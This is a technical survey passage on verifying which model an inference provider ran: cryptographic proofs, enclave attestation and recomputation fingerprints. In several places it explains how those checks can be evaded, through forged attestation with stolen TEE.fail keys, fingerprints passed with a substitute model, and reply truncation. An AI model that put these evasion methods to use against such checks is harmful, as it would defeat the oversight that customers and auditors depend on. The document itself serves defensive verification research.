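The list 0, 1, 2, 6 can serve as a tiny set of weights. The prover can evaluate its polynomial at (5, 3) by repeatedly folding the list in half. Each fold replaces a number a from the first half and its partner b from the second with (1 − r)a + rb, where r is the challenge for that fold. With r = 5, the pair 0 and 2 becomes 10, and the pair 1 and 6 becomes 26. With r = 3, the pair 10 and 26 becomes 58, the same value as before. The prover must still convince the verifier that it folded the committed list and not another one.

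Hash-based schemes solve this with an error-correcting code. Solberg's prover encodes the data with a code that doubles its length and makes any two different lists differ in at least half of their positions. It then builds a Merkle tree over the encoded data, folds the data into successively shorter versions, and commits to each one. The prover opens random positions so that the verifier can compare each version with the next. A substantial change would leave errors in many positions, so Solberg's verifier needs to check only 153 random positions in each column of weights, however long the column is.

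Elliptic-curve schemes commit to data by computing a weighted sum of fixed points on a curve, with the data as the weights. Nobody knows a practical way to find two sets of data with the same sum. The final proofs are usually shorter than those of hash-based schemes, but a sufficiently powerful quantum computer could break elliptic-curve schemes. Some versions also need a trusted setup, in which somebody generates secret numbers and then has to destroy them. Hash-based schemes avoid this setup and are probably safe from quantum computers.

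Xia and colleagues ran one transformer layer through the same proof software with both kinds of commitment. The hash-based proof was about seven times as large, but took about a third less time to create and about 60% less time to check. The two versions used different finite fields, so the commitment scheme may not explain the whole difference.

### Replacing the verifier's challenges with hashes

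The order of messages in a sumcheck matters. A prover that knew the first challenge would be 5 could defend the false total of 10 by sending 50X + 77. Modulo 97, the values of this line at 0 and 1 add up to 10, and its value at 5 is 36, the correct number. The prover could then answer honestly in the remaining rounds, and the verifier would accept the false total.

A live verifier prevents this by waiting for each message before picking a challenge. But only that verifier is convinced, since anyone else might suspect that the two sides had agreed on the challenges. The *Fiat-Shamir* method solves this by calculating each challenge as a hash of everything the prover has sent so far. Changing 7X + 1 to 50X + 77 also changes the challenge, almost certainly to something other than 5. The prover can therefore produce the whole proof alone, and anyone can recompute the hashes. Solberg's proofs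 contain about a million such challenges. Leaving even one important value out of the hash can make cheating possible again.

A prover working alone can also retry in private. With a 2% chance of success per attempt, as in the example modulo 97, it would need about 50 attempts, which a computer could make almost instantly. In Solberg's system the chance is about 2⁻¹⁰³ per attempt, so even after 2⁶⁰ hashes (roughly a billion billion), a cheating prover would have less than one chance in eight trillion of succeeding.

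### Keeping the weights secret

Sumcheck does not hide the data (ZKProof, 2020). In the worked example, the message 7X + 1 reveals that the first two numbers in the list add up to 1 and the last two add up to 8. Enough such sums would reveal the whole list.

The usual remedy is to mask the messages with random noise. Before the sumcheck begins, the prover commits to a random polynomial s and states its total. The verifier picks a random number ρ, and the two sides run the sumcheck on g + ρs. The messages now look random, but the verifier can still check the claimed total of g. *A Zero Knowledge Sumcheck and its Applications* (2017) constructs zero-knowledge versions of sumcheck and GKR.

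The commitments also have to hide their contents, and Solberg's do not. Each proof reveals a few random positions from every column of encoded weights, and anyone who has half of a column's positions can reconstruct the rest. The paper calculates that a customer could recover every weight of a closed model after about 19,000 proofs. A popular service could answer that many requests in minutes. Solberg plans to add a zero-knowledge layer.

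Other systems, including *NanoZK* and Anthropic's FlashProve, already hide the weights. This can take little extra computation. Dalal's *An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude* reports that a tool called VEIL adds zero-knowledge to hash-based systems with about 3% more work by the prover.

*NanoZK* can hide the customer's prompt from an auditor, but the provider still reads it, as it would without a proof.

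### One token or the whole reply

A language model runs once for every token it generates, so the obvious approach is to prove each run separately. For a 1,000-token prompt and a 500-token reply, this takes 500 proofs. The first covers 1,000 positions and the last covers 1,499, for a total of about 625,000, nearly all of them repeats.

Once the reply exists, though, the prover doesn't need to generate it again. It can run the prompt and the finished reply through the model in a single pass, as if all of it were a prompt, and prove that each token was the right choice given the tokens before it. Each position depends only on earlier ones, so an exact integer model gives the same scores as it did when generating the reply. In the example, one proof covers 1,499 positions and 500 token choices.

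In *zkGPT*, Qu, Sun and colleagues (2025) proved inference for GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, while keeping its weights private. In *DeepProve*, Gailly, Hishon-Rezaizadeh and colleagues (2026) say that zkGPT covers a single token and that their own system is the first to prove a complete reply efficiently. DeepProve works for GPT-2 and for the smallest version of Google's Gemma 3. Solberg's system, which proves complete replies from models about a hundred times larger, must also prove that the reply ended at a stop token or at the maximum length. The tokens in a correct reply remain correct if the reply is cut short, so without this check the provider could save money by shortening answers.

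By contrast, Solberg reports that a FlashProve proof checks only one token by default, the greedy choice after up to 1,024 tokens. An optional setting checks every token in a stored reply, but against a looser standard than greedy choice, and it would not detect that the provider had cut the reply short. Checking one token may be enough for an evaluator who only wants to know which weights are running, but a customer with a complaint about a particular answer needs the whole reply checked.

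### One proof for each layer

A single proof for a whole network can require more memory than a machine has. *NanoZK* therefore proves each layer separately, so a machine needs to hold only one layer's calculations at a time, and different machines can prove different layers at once.

If each layer is proved separately, a provider could cheat by proving layer 4 correctly, discarding its output, and then proving layer 5 correctly on a different input. To prevent this, the provider must publish a commitment to the values passed between each pair of consecutive layers. The proof for layer 4 shows that its output matches the commitment B₄, and the proof for layer 5 shows that its input matches the same B₄. Each proof also shows that the layer's weights belong to the Merkle tree that the provider published for the model.

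The provider then links the boundaries with the hash function SHA-256:

c₄ = SHA-256(c₃, B₄, 4)

and so on for each layer, which fixes the commitments and their order. The verifier calculates these hashes outside the proofs. Putting a single hash inside a proof would have added about 25,000 constraints, or equations for the prover to satisfy. The errors from the separate proofs add up, but even for 32 layers *NanoZK* puts the chance of accepting a false result at about 3 × 10⁻³⁷.

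Each layer needs two proofs of about 3.5 kilobytes each, so a 12-layer network needs about 83 kilobytes in total. The evidence for larger models is limited. *NanoZK* reports complete measured proofs only for layers that represent each token with up to 128 numbers, while the smallest GPT-2 uses 768. Its figures for GPT-2 are projections from smaller layers.

To save time, an auditor can check only some of the layers. *NanoZK* ranks them by how strongly a change to their weights affects the output. In GPT-2, the top six of the 12 layers account for 64.7% of this sensitivity, compared with 54.3% for six random layers. Checking the top six helps against accidental errors, but a dishonest provider who knows the ranking could cheat in the other six. The auditor therefore has to choose the layers unpredictably, after the provider has committed to all the layer boundaries. If the provider altered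 one layer, checking a random half would catch it half the time.

A prover can also combine many small proofs into one. Wang divides each layer of DeepSeek-V3, a model with 671 billion parameters, into small pieces and proves each piece. The system then merges the proofs in pairs, each time proving that both are valid, until one proof is left. The final proof stays the same size however large the model is, but each merge adds work for the prover. *OpenLLM* (Yang, Ren and colleagues, 2026) also builds proofs from small parts, one for each basic operation, which developers can combine for models with different architectures.

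### Why proving takes longer than running

Solberg's prover takes 41 to 50 times as long as running the same model, even though sumcheck can prove a matrix product with less work than multiplying the matrices. Matrix products are only part of the prover's work, and Xia and colleagues give four reasons why proving a whole model is so slow.

AI chips get much of their speed from calculating with 8-bit and 16-bit numbers. Elliptic-curve proofs use numbers of about 256 bits, and multiplying two of them takes many smaller multiplications. Newer hash-based systems help by using numbers of 31 to 64 bits, but until very recently provers didn't use the tensor cores, the parts of a graphics chip that do most of a model's calculations.

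The prover also has to handle much more data. In normal use, a model can discard most intermediate values once the next operation has used them, but a proof has to account for all of them and for every lookup. Xia and colleagues cite a proof for one step of fine-tuning, or further training, of a model with seven billion parameters. The proof allocated about 2.9 terabytes of memory across all the model's layers, around 200 times the size of the weights at 16 bits each. Long texts are especially demanding because attention, the part of the model that compares tokens with one another, requires a number of comparisons that grows with the square of the length.

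The prover then has to encode and hash much of this data, or combine it with points on an elliptic curve, none of which is needed just to run the model. A high-end server processor took 463 seconds to commit to a single polynomial with 268 million coefficients (about 1.1 gigabytes of data) and prove one of its values.

Finally, the data may not fit on the graphics chip, so the prover has to move it back and forth or recalculate it. In Xia and colleagues' own measurements, these transfers took at most 8% of the proving time. Running out of memory was the bigger problem. One fine-tuning proof for a 13-billion-parameter model needed 45 gigabytes, so it could not run on a 40-gigabyte chip.

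Some proving steps don't take longer when the text is longer. In the fine-tuning tests with the seven-billion-parameter model, opening the commitments to the weights took about 11.5 seconds for inputs of both 64 and 2,048 tokens, so the time per token fell as the input grew. The time to open the commitments to intermediate values rose from 6.2 to 54.6 seconds. Faster proofs therefore depend heavily on committing to less. Thaler (2025) argues in *Sum-check Is All You Need* that sumcheck helps most here, because it lets a prover establish many intermediate values without committing to them. Solberg's system does this with the attention scores, which the verifier checks through the queries and keys that produced them.

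## Hardware attestation: trusting the chip to say what it ran

Hardware attestation avoids the slow work of proving every calculation. The model runs inside a trusted execution environment, or *enclave*, and the chip signs a statement of what software it loaded. The provider can run ordinary floating-point code without converting the model to integers, and the check covers long replies as easily as single tokens. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) reports that running in an enclave slows well-configured systems on NVIDIA's B200 chips by 1% to 3%.

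An enclave can also hide the prompt from the company that runs the machine, which a cryptographic proof of inference does not do. Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) describes this as a separation of roles in which a cloud company runs the chip, the chip's maker secures it, and the customer controls the data. The Canadian AI company Cohere already sells an encrypted version of its hosting service, and its *Security Model* lists Cohere itself among the parties that cannot read a customer's prompts.

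The signed statement proves less than a cryptographic proof does. *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), a primer on AMD's version of the technology, explains that attestation shows which code the machine loaded, but not that the code is correct.

### One session, step by step

The details differ between manufacturers, but a typical session has six steps.

1. **The maker gives the chip a key.** During manufacture, the maker builds a secret into each chip, and the chip derives a signing key from it. The maker also certifies the matching public key, so that anyone who trusts the maker can check the chip's signatures.
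2. **The machine measures its software.** At start-up, each program is hashed before it runs, and the result goes into a running value: new value = hash(old value, hash of the next program). Changing one byte of any program changes the final value, which is called the *measurement*. Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) calls this process measured boot.
3. **The client sends a fresh random number.** Without it, a provider could record a statement from an honest machine in March and present it again in June.
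4. **The chip signs a statement.** It contains the measurement, the client's random number and usually a public key that the software has just generated inside the enclave. The matching private key never leaves the enclave.
5. **The client checks the statement.** It follows the certificates back to the maker and compares the measurement with published values. For the GPU's driver and firmware, *EnclaveX* (2026) fetches the expected values from a service that NVIDIA runs. For its own software, Cohere uses open-source code and a reproducible build, which lets anyone compile the code and get the same measurement.
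6. **The keys are released.** The client encrypts its prompt so that only the enclave can read it. If the weights are secret, a keyserver makes the same checks before it sends the enclave the key to decrypt them.

The client now knows what the machine loaded, but it may also want evidence about a particular answer to show someone else. *Optimistic TEE-Rollups* (Chan, Ding and colleagues, 2025) proposes having the hardware sign a hash of the prompt, a hash of the reply and a random number together. The design adds cryptographic proofs for a random sample of answers in case the hardware is compromised.

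### Joining the processor to the GPU

A GPU does most of a language model's arithmetic, but a CPU splits the prompt into tokens, loads the weights and launches each operation. *Mind the Trust Gap* (2025) explains that the CPU therefore has to act as an enclave as well. The paper comes from Hazy Research, a Stanford group that built a private chat service on NVIDIA's H100.

On current servers, Intel's TDX or AMD's SEV-SNP encrypts the memory of a whole *virtual machine*, a simulated computer that shares the hardware with others. NVIDIA's confidential mode protects the GPU. *PAL*M* (2026) describes how, before trusting the GPU, the virtual machine must obtain a signed token showing that the GPU has the expected configuration. The CPU and GPU then encrypt everything that passes between them. If the model needs several GPUs, the links between those are encrypted too.

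The client usually receives one combined report. In *C8s* (2026), a design for running many protected machines together, the report includes the GPU's evidence, but the processor is the trust anchor. A forged processor attestation can therefore undermine the evidence from a sound GPU.

Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe two other arrangements. In the first, a GPU could decrypt the prompt itself, and the processor would pass along data it cannot read. In the second, an accelerator with no protection of its own could be attached to the processor's enclave, which would depend on the surrounding system to keep the accelerator isolated.

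### From a measurement to a model

The start-up measurement identifies software, but a model's weights can take up hundreds of gigabytes and are often loaded later. A provider could start the approved serving program and then load a smaller model without changing the measurement.

One remedy is to include a fingerprint of the weights in the measured software and have the program refuse to load any other weights. Another is for the program to hash the weights as it loads them and include the hash in a signed statement. *PAL\*M* uses attestation in a similar way to certify properties of large models on an Intel processor with an H100. Like a commitment, the fingerprint alone does not show which product the weights belong to.

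Red Hat's *Enhancing AI inference security with confidential computing* describes models that the owner encrypts and signs, so that they are unusable until they reach an attested enclave. This protects the owner against theft, but it doesn't prove to users which model is running, because the owner still decides which model to encrypt. Chan and colleagues add a public registry that lists the approved measurements for each model name. Their measurement identifies the program, so the registry identifies the weights only if that program will load no other weights.

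A provider may also want to keep its serving software secret, but then customers cannot compile it to check the measurement. *Attestable Audit* (2026) proposes running the software's builder and an auditor inside their own enclaves. Customers would then receive a certificate that the software has a stated property, without seeing the code.

### How much speed it costs

The table shows how much throughput (tokens generated per second) providers lose by turning protection on. The H100 figures come from *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (Wang, Waqas and Smith, 2026), and the B200 figures come from Asad and Grunseid. Wang and colleagues report losses of 17.7% and 21.1% as a share of the speed with protection on. The table gives all losses as a share of the speed with protection off, so its H100 figures are lower.

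| Hardware | Model | Load and software | Throughput lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| One H100 | Mistral-7B | 10 requests a second | 15.0% |
| One H100 | Qwen3-30B | 5 requests a second | 17.5% |
| One B200 | Qwen3-8B | 16 to 64 requests at once, standard software | 34% to 39% |
| One B200 | Qwen2.5-72B | Up to 32 requests at once, adapted software | Less than 1% |
| One B200 | Nemotron-3-Super-120B | 16 to 64 requests at once, standard software | 2.8% falling to 1.7% |
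| Four B200s | MiniMax-M2.7 (229B) | 32 requests at once, adapted software | 1.5% |
| Eight B200s | MiniMax-M2.7 (229B) | 32 requests at once, adapted software | 2.8% to 3.6% |

The largest loss is for one of the smallest models, and it is caused by software. Normally, a GPU starts on the next token while it is still sending the last one back to the processor. In protected mode, standard serving software makes it wait. Asad and Grunseid moved the copying to a separate thread, which let the GPU keep working. That change was not yet standard in the main serving programs when they ran their tests, so a customer who switches protection on without it could lose a third of their capacity.

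On a single GPU, most of the slowdown during decoding comes from the instructions the processor sends to the GPU, each of which takes about 12 microseconds longer in protected mode. The encryption itself takes little time. vLLM, a popular serving program, sends about 185 instructions per decoding step, which adds roughly 2.2 milliseconds. In a test with eight requests at once, a step took 4.5 milliseconds without protection and 6.8 with it. Recording the instructions in advance and sending them in one bundle removes most of this delay. In a synthetic test, bundling reduced the slowdown from 2.41 times to 1.04 times.

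Encrypting traffic between GPUs adds overhead that software cannot remove. This overhead is highest during prefill, so it affects short replies most. For MiniMax-M2.7 on eight GPUs with 1,024-token prompts, the performance loss was 14.4% for 256-token replies but only 1.1% for 2,048-token replies. The number of simultaneous requests had a smaller effect. With 2,048-token replies, there was no measured loss at up to eight requests and a loss of about 5% at 64 or more.

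On the H100, protection also made customers wait 22% to 28% longer for the first token. The larger model peaked at 0.84 requests a second instead of 1.01. Wang and colleagues recommend reserving 15% to 25% more capacity. They did not measure what caused the slowdown, so the B200's lower losses could come from the newer chip, the better-tuned software or both.

Neither team tested whether the protection works. Asad and Grunseid also left out the time needed for attestation and for starting a protected machine. In their data, copying between processor and GPU is 15 to 19 times slower in protected mode. The slowdown hardly matters once the weights are loaded, but it would delay a service that often switches models.

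### What today's services let outsiders check

Providers have reasons to build these services besides proving which model ran. *Private AI clouds are the future of inference* points out that a company that cannot read its customers' prompts cannot be forced to hand them over. If the weights are also encrypted, a thief has to break the same protection to steal them.

Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* (2024) describes a system that handles requests too demanding for an iPhone or Mac. In this design, Apple publishes its server software for researchers to inspect and records each release in a public log. A user's device sends data only to servers whose attestation matches an entry in the log.

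In June 2026, Apple extended Private Cloud Compute to Google's data centres, where it runs on NVIDIA's Blackwell chips. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* describes a public ledger of the hardware and two independent roots of trust, which should make it harder to use one stolen key to pass off a fake server as genuine. Patil and Lagar-Cavilla (2026), who work on Google's cloud service, write that the platform meets Apple's goals for security, confidentiality and transparency. InfoQ (2026) reports that the platform was still in preview in July and that the certificate company DigiCert provides attestation independent of Google's own.

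These services, like Meta's Private Processing for AI features in WhatsApp, are designed mainly for privacy. Outsiders can use Apple's log to see which software release handled a request. But Apple keeps its server models secret, so outsiders have no copy of the weights to compare with a fingerprint.

Cohere's encrypted service, launched in September 2026, gives business customers more to inspect. *Cohere's Model Vault now encrypts AI inference so even Cohere cannot see* (Kerner, 2026) reported at launch that the company planned to open its full serving software to independent auditors. Cohere says attestation will detect an attempt to substitute different code. It lists the virtual machine's image, the rules for what may run on it and the programs inside as trusted components, but does not mention the model's weights. A customer who wants to verify which model is running would need to ask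 whether any of those components ties the service to specific weights.

Anthropic's *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines* describes a design, still at the research stage, in which a small program called the loader decrypts prompts and weights and passes them to the accelerator. Most of the serving software stays outside the protected part, so engineers can change it often without weakening the protection. The loader accepts only programs that several engineers have reviewed, and a keyserver gives it decryption keys only after checking its attestation. Anthropic is also exploring keyservers run by other parties. Until outsiders run one or can check the attestation themselves, they have to trust Anthropic about which model the loader received.

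Customers can check the most when they rent a protected machine and install an open model on it. They choose the software that the chip measures and can fingerprint the public weights themselves. Customers of a ready-made service have to trust more. NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model* warns that the hardware does not protect against a malicious software image from the model's provider, or against an application that logs the prompts it receives. An enclave running such software could still pass attestation.

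### Attacks on the hardware

In September and October 2025, researchers published three attacks that use an interposer, a small device placed between a server's processor and its memory.

| Attack | Cost of equipment | What it broke |
|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM | Less than €50 | Memory protected by Intel's SGX and AMD's SEV-SNP |
| WireTap | About $1,000 | Intel's SGX, including its attestation keys |
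| TEE.fail | Less than $1,000 | Attestation keys for Intel's SGX and TDX, and signing keys inside machines protected by AMD's SEV-SNP |

SGX is an older Intel technology that protects single programs instead of whole virtual machines. The price of Battering RAM comes from KU Leuven, whose researchers developed the attack with colleagues in Britain. The WireTap figure comes from The Hacker News (2025). *TEE.fail*, by Chuang, Seto and colleagues, reports that earlier work had put the cost of intercepting memory traffic at around $170,000. Chuang, Seto and colleagues built their own equipment from second-hand parts.

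*TEE Anchor* (2026) traces both Battering RAM and TEE.fail to the way server processors encrypt memory. The same data at the same address always produces the same encrypted result, so the encrypted data still reveals information. A real fix needs new hardware. Intel's SGX for personal computers avoided the problem by mixing in a value that changed with every write. Chuang and colleagues explain that Intel dropped this protection on servers to protect up to a terabyte of memory instead of 512 megabytes.

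TEE.fail matters most for checking AI models. With a stolen Intel key, Chuang and colleagues could sign false statements about any machine. They ran a language model chat program without any protection, and it still passed NVIDIA's attestation because they presented evidence from a GPU in another computer as their own. They did not need to break the NVIDIA chip. A dishonest provider could use the same weakness to serve a smaller model than promised, with attestation that looks genuine.

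The manufacturers do not regard these attacks as failures of their products. Intel (2025) replied that it had said in 2021 that its memory encryption offers only limited protection against someone with physical access. It said it would not list WireTap or Battering RAM in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities, but pointed to an optional setting on newer processors that gives extra protection against attacks like Battering RAM. Intel kept this position in *TEE.fail* (2025). AMD announced no plans for a fix in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025), since SEV-SNP is not meant to stop physical attacks. NVIDIA's documentation also treats physical attacks as out of scope.

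In May 2026, *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* reported a software-only attack that needs no interposer. It extracted a root secret from AMD's EPYC Milan processors, which each chip uses to derive its attestation key. Excluding physical attacks from the threat model doesn't rule out this attack. A verifier has to decide which generations of chip it will still accept, even if their attestation reports look up to date.

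### When the operator owns the machine

*TEE Anchor* notes that locked doors and guards make large cloud companies' data centres harder to attack physically. That may be enough for a customer who mainly fears hackers. KU Leuven's researchers caution that maintenance staff or a government could still get to a server, and that Battering RAM leaves no trace.

Guards do not prevent hardware tampering if they work for the company being checked. An operator that owns its machines can open one in private, take as long as it likes and buy another if it breaks the first. With TEE.fail, the operator needs to succeed only once, because a stolen Intel key can sign statements about any number of other machines. According to the *AMD SEV-SNP* primer, most cloud enclaves rely on the assumption that the customer distrusts the cloud company's software but trusts the company not to tamper with the hardware.

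*Attestable Audit* therefore recommends a neutral host that has no reason to cheat for either side. A laboratory that rents its machines meets this condition better than one that owns its data centres, though some cloud companies also invest in the laboratories they host. *TEE Anchor* proposes that an organisation vouch for particular machines. Chuang and colleagues report that some blockchain projects are adding checks that a chip is in a secure data centre, or accepting only chips on an approved list. Intel suggests that owners identify the machines they control during attestation. All of these approaches require the customer to trust an organisation again, as well as the chip.

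Laboratories that want to protect their model weights have the same problem. Pattern Labs and Anthropic cite a RAND report that calls for enclaves with protection against physical attacks when stealing a model would be especially dangerous. Intel and AMD say their current server processors do not fully provide this protection.

States checking each other have the fewest options, because each could tamper with its own chips and they may not agree on a neutral host. A Chinese inspector checking an American data centre would also have to trust keys certified by American chip manufacturers, and those companies might help their government produce false attestations.

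### A sealed box with an open processor

Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or FlexHEG, is a proposal to put an AI chip in a tamper-proof enclosure with a second chip called a guarantee processor. The guarantee processor would monitor the AI chip's work, check it against agreed rules and issue signed statements about what ran. If someone tries to open the enclosure, it is meant to disable the hardware or erase its keys.

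The guarantee processor's design would be fully open, and rival governments could inspect the factory that makes it, so both sides could accept its signatures without trusting one country's manufacturer or the company that makes the AI chip. The rules could also cover more than which software was loaded, such as whether a chip is being used for training.

FlexHEG needs factory inspections because an open design does not prove that a finished chip matches it. Its enclosure would also have to withstand a state that can practise breaking into many copies, while still letting power, cooling and fast data connections through. As of August 2026, little progress had been visible since the first papers. FlexHEG is a design for future hardware, so it cannot yet be used to check the machines now running AI models.

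## Recomputation and statistical checks: running part of the work again

In recomputation, the provider keeps a record of each request and reply, and someone else who has the weights reruns a few of the requests to see whether the results match. This requires no special chips or new cryptography, and for most of these methods the provider can keep using its normal software.

Checking a reply also takes less computation than generating it. The checker already has the finished reply, so it can process the prompt and reply together in a single pass, as Solberg's prover does. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) says a single pass often handles three to five times as many tokens per second as generation. *TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) reports checks up to 100 times faster than the original run, and *VeriLLM* (Wang, Qu and colleagues, 2025) estimates that a check takes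 about 1% of the original computation. The speedup probably depends on how busy the provider is. A chip generating a single reply has to read all the weights from memory for every token, while a busy service uses each read for many replies. Even if checking is only three times as fast, rerunning one reply in a hundred would add less than 1% to the total computation.

Laboratories can also use these checks to find their own mistakes. Karvonen and colleagues cite a bug at Anthropic that went unnoticed for weeks in 2025. The bug stopped the service from choosing the most likely tokens, so some English prompts got replies containing Thai or Chinese characters.

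### Why the same model gives different numbers

The main obstacle is that running the same model twice on the same input often gives slightly different results. Computers store real numbers with a limited number of digits and round after each addition, so the order of the additions affects the total. In double precision, the standard 64-bit format,

(10¹⁶ − 10¹⁶) + 1 = 1, but 10¹⁶ + (−10¹⁶ + 1) = 0.

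Around 10¹⁶, this format can store only even whole numbers, so −10¹⁶ + 1 rounds back to −10¹⁶. In bfloat16, a 16-bit format common in language models, −512 + 1 rounds back to −512 in the same way.

A graphics chip splits a long sum into blocks, adds up the blocks in parallel and combines the results. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) explains that the split depends on the batch size, the number of requests the server processes together. So a customer who sends the same prompt twice can get different answers because the service was busier the second time.

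Willison (2025) summarises research by the AI company Thinking Machines Lab on why a language model can give different outputs for the same input. The main cause is that the load on the server varies, and the batch size varies with it. The company rejected the popular explanation that threads on the chip finish in an unpredictable order, because a run of a language model usually contains no operation that depends on this order.

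These tiny differences can change which token is chosen when two tokens have nearly the same score, and one different token can change the rest of the reply. In a test by Thinking Machines that Karvonen and colleagues cite, 1,000 runs of the same prompt on Qwen3-235B produced 80 different replies, even with greedy decoding.

Changing the chip also changes the results. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (Cankaya, 2026) explains that NVIDIA's chips add products in groups whose size is fixed in the hardware and differs between generations. The chips also use their own approximations for functions such as exponentials. Software updates can have a similar effect. Updating CUDA, NVIDIA's software for programming its chips, from version 11.8 to 12.1 changed one model's internal values by 1% to 5%.

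### Making the bits match

Deterministic inference, which always gives the same bits for the same input, would make checking simple. One way to get it is to replace the *kernels*, the small programs that carry out each operation on the chip, with batch-invariant ones, which add numbers in the same order however many requests the server is handling. Thinking Machines released a set of these in September 2025, and LMSYS built on them to offer deterministic inference in SGLang, a program for serving models.

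According to Cankaya, the Thinking Machines kernels reduced throughput by about 20%. In April 2026, the Chinese company DeepSeek said in the technical report on its V4 models that its own batch-invariant kernels added minimal overhead overall and negligible overhead during decoding. If other providers can match that, speed will no longer be a good reason to avoid deterministic inference.

Batch-invariant kernels can still give different bits on different types of chip. *Verde* (2025) introduces RepOps, a library of operations that give identical results across hardware. RepOps adds about 60% overhead for a one-billion-parameter Llama model on an A100, an NVIDIA chip from 2020.

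Cankaya, who works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit, leaves the provider's software alone. Instead, the provider records what a checker needs to reproduce the rounding:

1. the type of chip
2. the exact weights, at the precision the service used
3. how the provider divided the work among several chips
4. the software versions, including any custom kernels
5. the batch size at each step

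Only the batch size changes from moment to moment, and the server can record it as one number per step. A server that mixes prefill and decoding in the same step also has to record each request's stage and length.

Cankaya tested this with unmodified versions of vLLM and HuggingFace Transformers. Under the same conditions, repeated runs gave identical bits, even on A100s rented from different companies. The exceptions were some models with integer weights. The kernel that unpacked these weights let several threads add to the same number in whatever order they arrived. Switching to another kernel solved the problem for one of the models.

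The checker doesn't need the same type of chip. Cankaya wrote a program that runs on an ordinary processor and imitates the chips' rounding. It includes a 4-gigabyte table with the chip's result for every possible 32-bit input to the exponential function. In a test of the attention calculations in Qwen3-4B, a small open model, all 71 million intermediate numbers matched those from a real chip.

So far, the emulator covers only NVIDIA chips and does not handle mixture-of-experts models. It can also fail on short texts when newer chips use some of NVIDIA's secret kernels. Emulation is slow, but a checker needs to emulate only a sample. For a model that uses 100 billion parameters per token, Cankaya estimates that checking 3,200 requests a day, each about 6,000 tokens long, would take about three server processors for the arithmetic alone, and at least ten times as many with the overhead of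 emulation.

Exact matching would be most useful between states that distrust each other, because a cheater could hide something in the small differences that a looser test tolerates. An exact test fails if a single bit is wrong. It can also reveal undeclared work on a chip, because rounding often changes with batch size. If a data centre secretly ran extra requests in the same batch, recomputing with the batch size it reported would often produce different bits.

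Batch-invariant kernels remove this clue, so Cankaya suggests that an agreement could require kernels that are sensitive to batch size. Even then, the method doesn't work for prefill on long prompts, because in Cankaya's tests the batch size no longer affected prefill results above about 4,000 tokens.

### Fingerprints of the model's internal values

A customer comparing several providers can't expect them all to use the same chips and software, so the check has to allow for rounding differences and still detect when a provider has substituted a cheaper model.

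TOPLOC, from the company Prime Intellect, compares the values in the model's last layer, just before it scores the possible tokens. For Llama 3.1 8B, storing all of these values would take 262 kilobytes for every 32 tokens, so TOPLOC uses only the 128 largest. Large values are also more reliable than small ones, because a small value can be what remains when large positive and negative numbers nearly cancel out. That remainder may be mostly rounding error, and it can be exactly zero in one run but not in another.

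Recording the position of each value would take more space than the values themselves, so the provider finds a polynomial that gives each value at its position. Suppose the two largest values are 5, at position 1, and 9, at position 3. The line 2x + 3 passes through both points, so the provider sends only the coefficients 2 and 3. The checker runs the model, finds its own two largest values and evaluates the line at their positions. If the provider ran the right model, those positions are 1 and 3, and the line gives 5 and 9, which the checker can compare with its own values.

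A different model's largest values might be 5 at position 1 and 2 at position 4. The provider would then send the line 6 − x, which gives 3 at position 3, where the checker expects 9. With 128 values, the polynomial has 128 two-byte coefficients. The modulus for the arithmetic brings the fingerprint to 258 bytes for every 32 tokens.

The checker then applies three thresholds. A floating-point number has an exponent, which gives its rough size, and a mantissa, which gives its digits. The check fails if too many exponents differ, or if the mean or median difference between the mantissas is too large. In tests on three models, Ong and colleagues detected every change of model, prompt or precision, with no false alarms. But Karvonen and colleagues report that TOPLOC's fixed thresholds do not detect smaller changes such as quantisation.

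Karvonen and colleagues propose another fingerprint, Activation-DiFR. The provider compresses the thousands of internal values for each token into a few numbers by multiplying them by a random matrix. The checker does the same with its own values and measures the distance between the two results. Two tokens were enough to detect 4-bit weights almost perfectly, and the fingerprints needed 25% to 75% less data than TOPLOC's for the same accuracy.

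Neither fingerprint shows that the right model wrote the reply. A provider could generate the text with a small model, run the finished text through the large model once and send a valid fingerprint. This might avoid much of the computation needed to generate the reply with the large model, because the provider could use the same single pass that makes checking fast. Karvonen and colleagues argue that the provider would save nothing, because it would still have to run the large model.

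### Repeating the choice of each token

A checker can close this gap by also checking how the service chose each token. vLLM and many similar programs add a random number to each token's score and pick the token with the highest total. A seed determines the random numbers, so a checker who knows the seed can repeat the choice.

Suppose three tokens have scores of 2, 1 and 0, and the seed gives the random numbers 0.3, 1.2 and −0.4. The totals are 2.3, 2.2 and −0.4, so the service should have picked the first token. If the reply contains the second token instead, rounding might explain it, because that token's total is only 0.1 lower. The third token's total is 2.7 lower, which is far too large a gap for rounding to explain.

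Token-DiFR, the test that Karvonen and colleagues built on this idea, caps the largest gaps, averages the gaps over many tokens and flags the provider if the average exceeds a threshold set from honest runs on trusted machines. More than 98% of tokens in honest runs matched exactly. A service with slightly wrong settings also gets most tokens right, so a single reply may not contain enough evidence to flag it.

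For two models with eight billion parameters each, the test needed 100 to 500 tokens to detect 4-bit weights or a wrong seed, with a false alarm rate of at most 1%. Detecting a KV cache stored at 8-bit precision took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens.

These results depend on which setups count as honest. Qwen3-30B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, varied more from one type of chip to another. When the threshold allowed for this variation, the standard test could not reliably distinguish a temperature of 1.1 from the promised 1.0. HuggingFace's software and vLLM both ran the advertised model, but they differed from each other about as much as an 8-bit KV cache differed from vLLM. Karvonen and colleagues left HuggingFace out of the honest group for their main results. When the checker used the same chips and software as the provider, a few thousand tokens were enough to detect every change the researchers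 tried.

Using the seed makes the test harder to cheat. A simpler test measures only how improbable the tokens are under the advertised model. Karvonen and colleagues passed that test with a quantised model by adjusting the temperature until the average improbability looked right, but the same method did not work against Token-DiFR.

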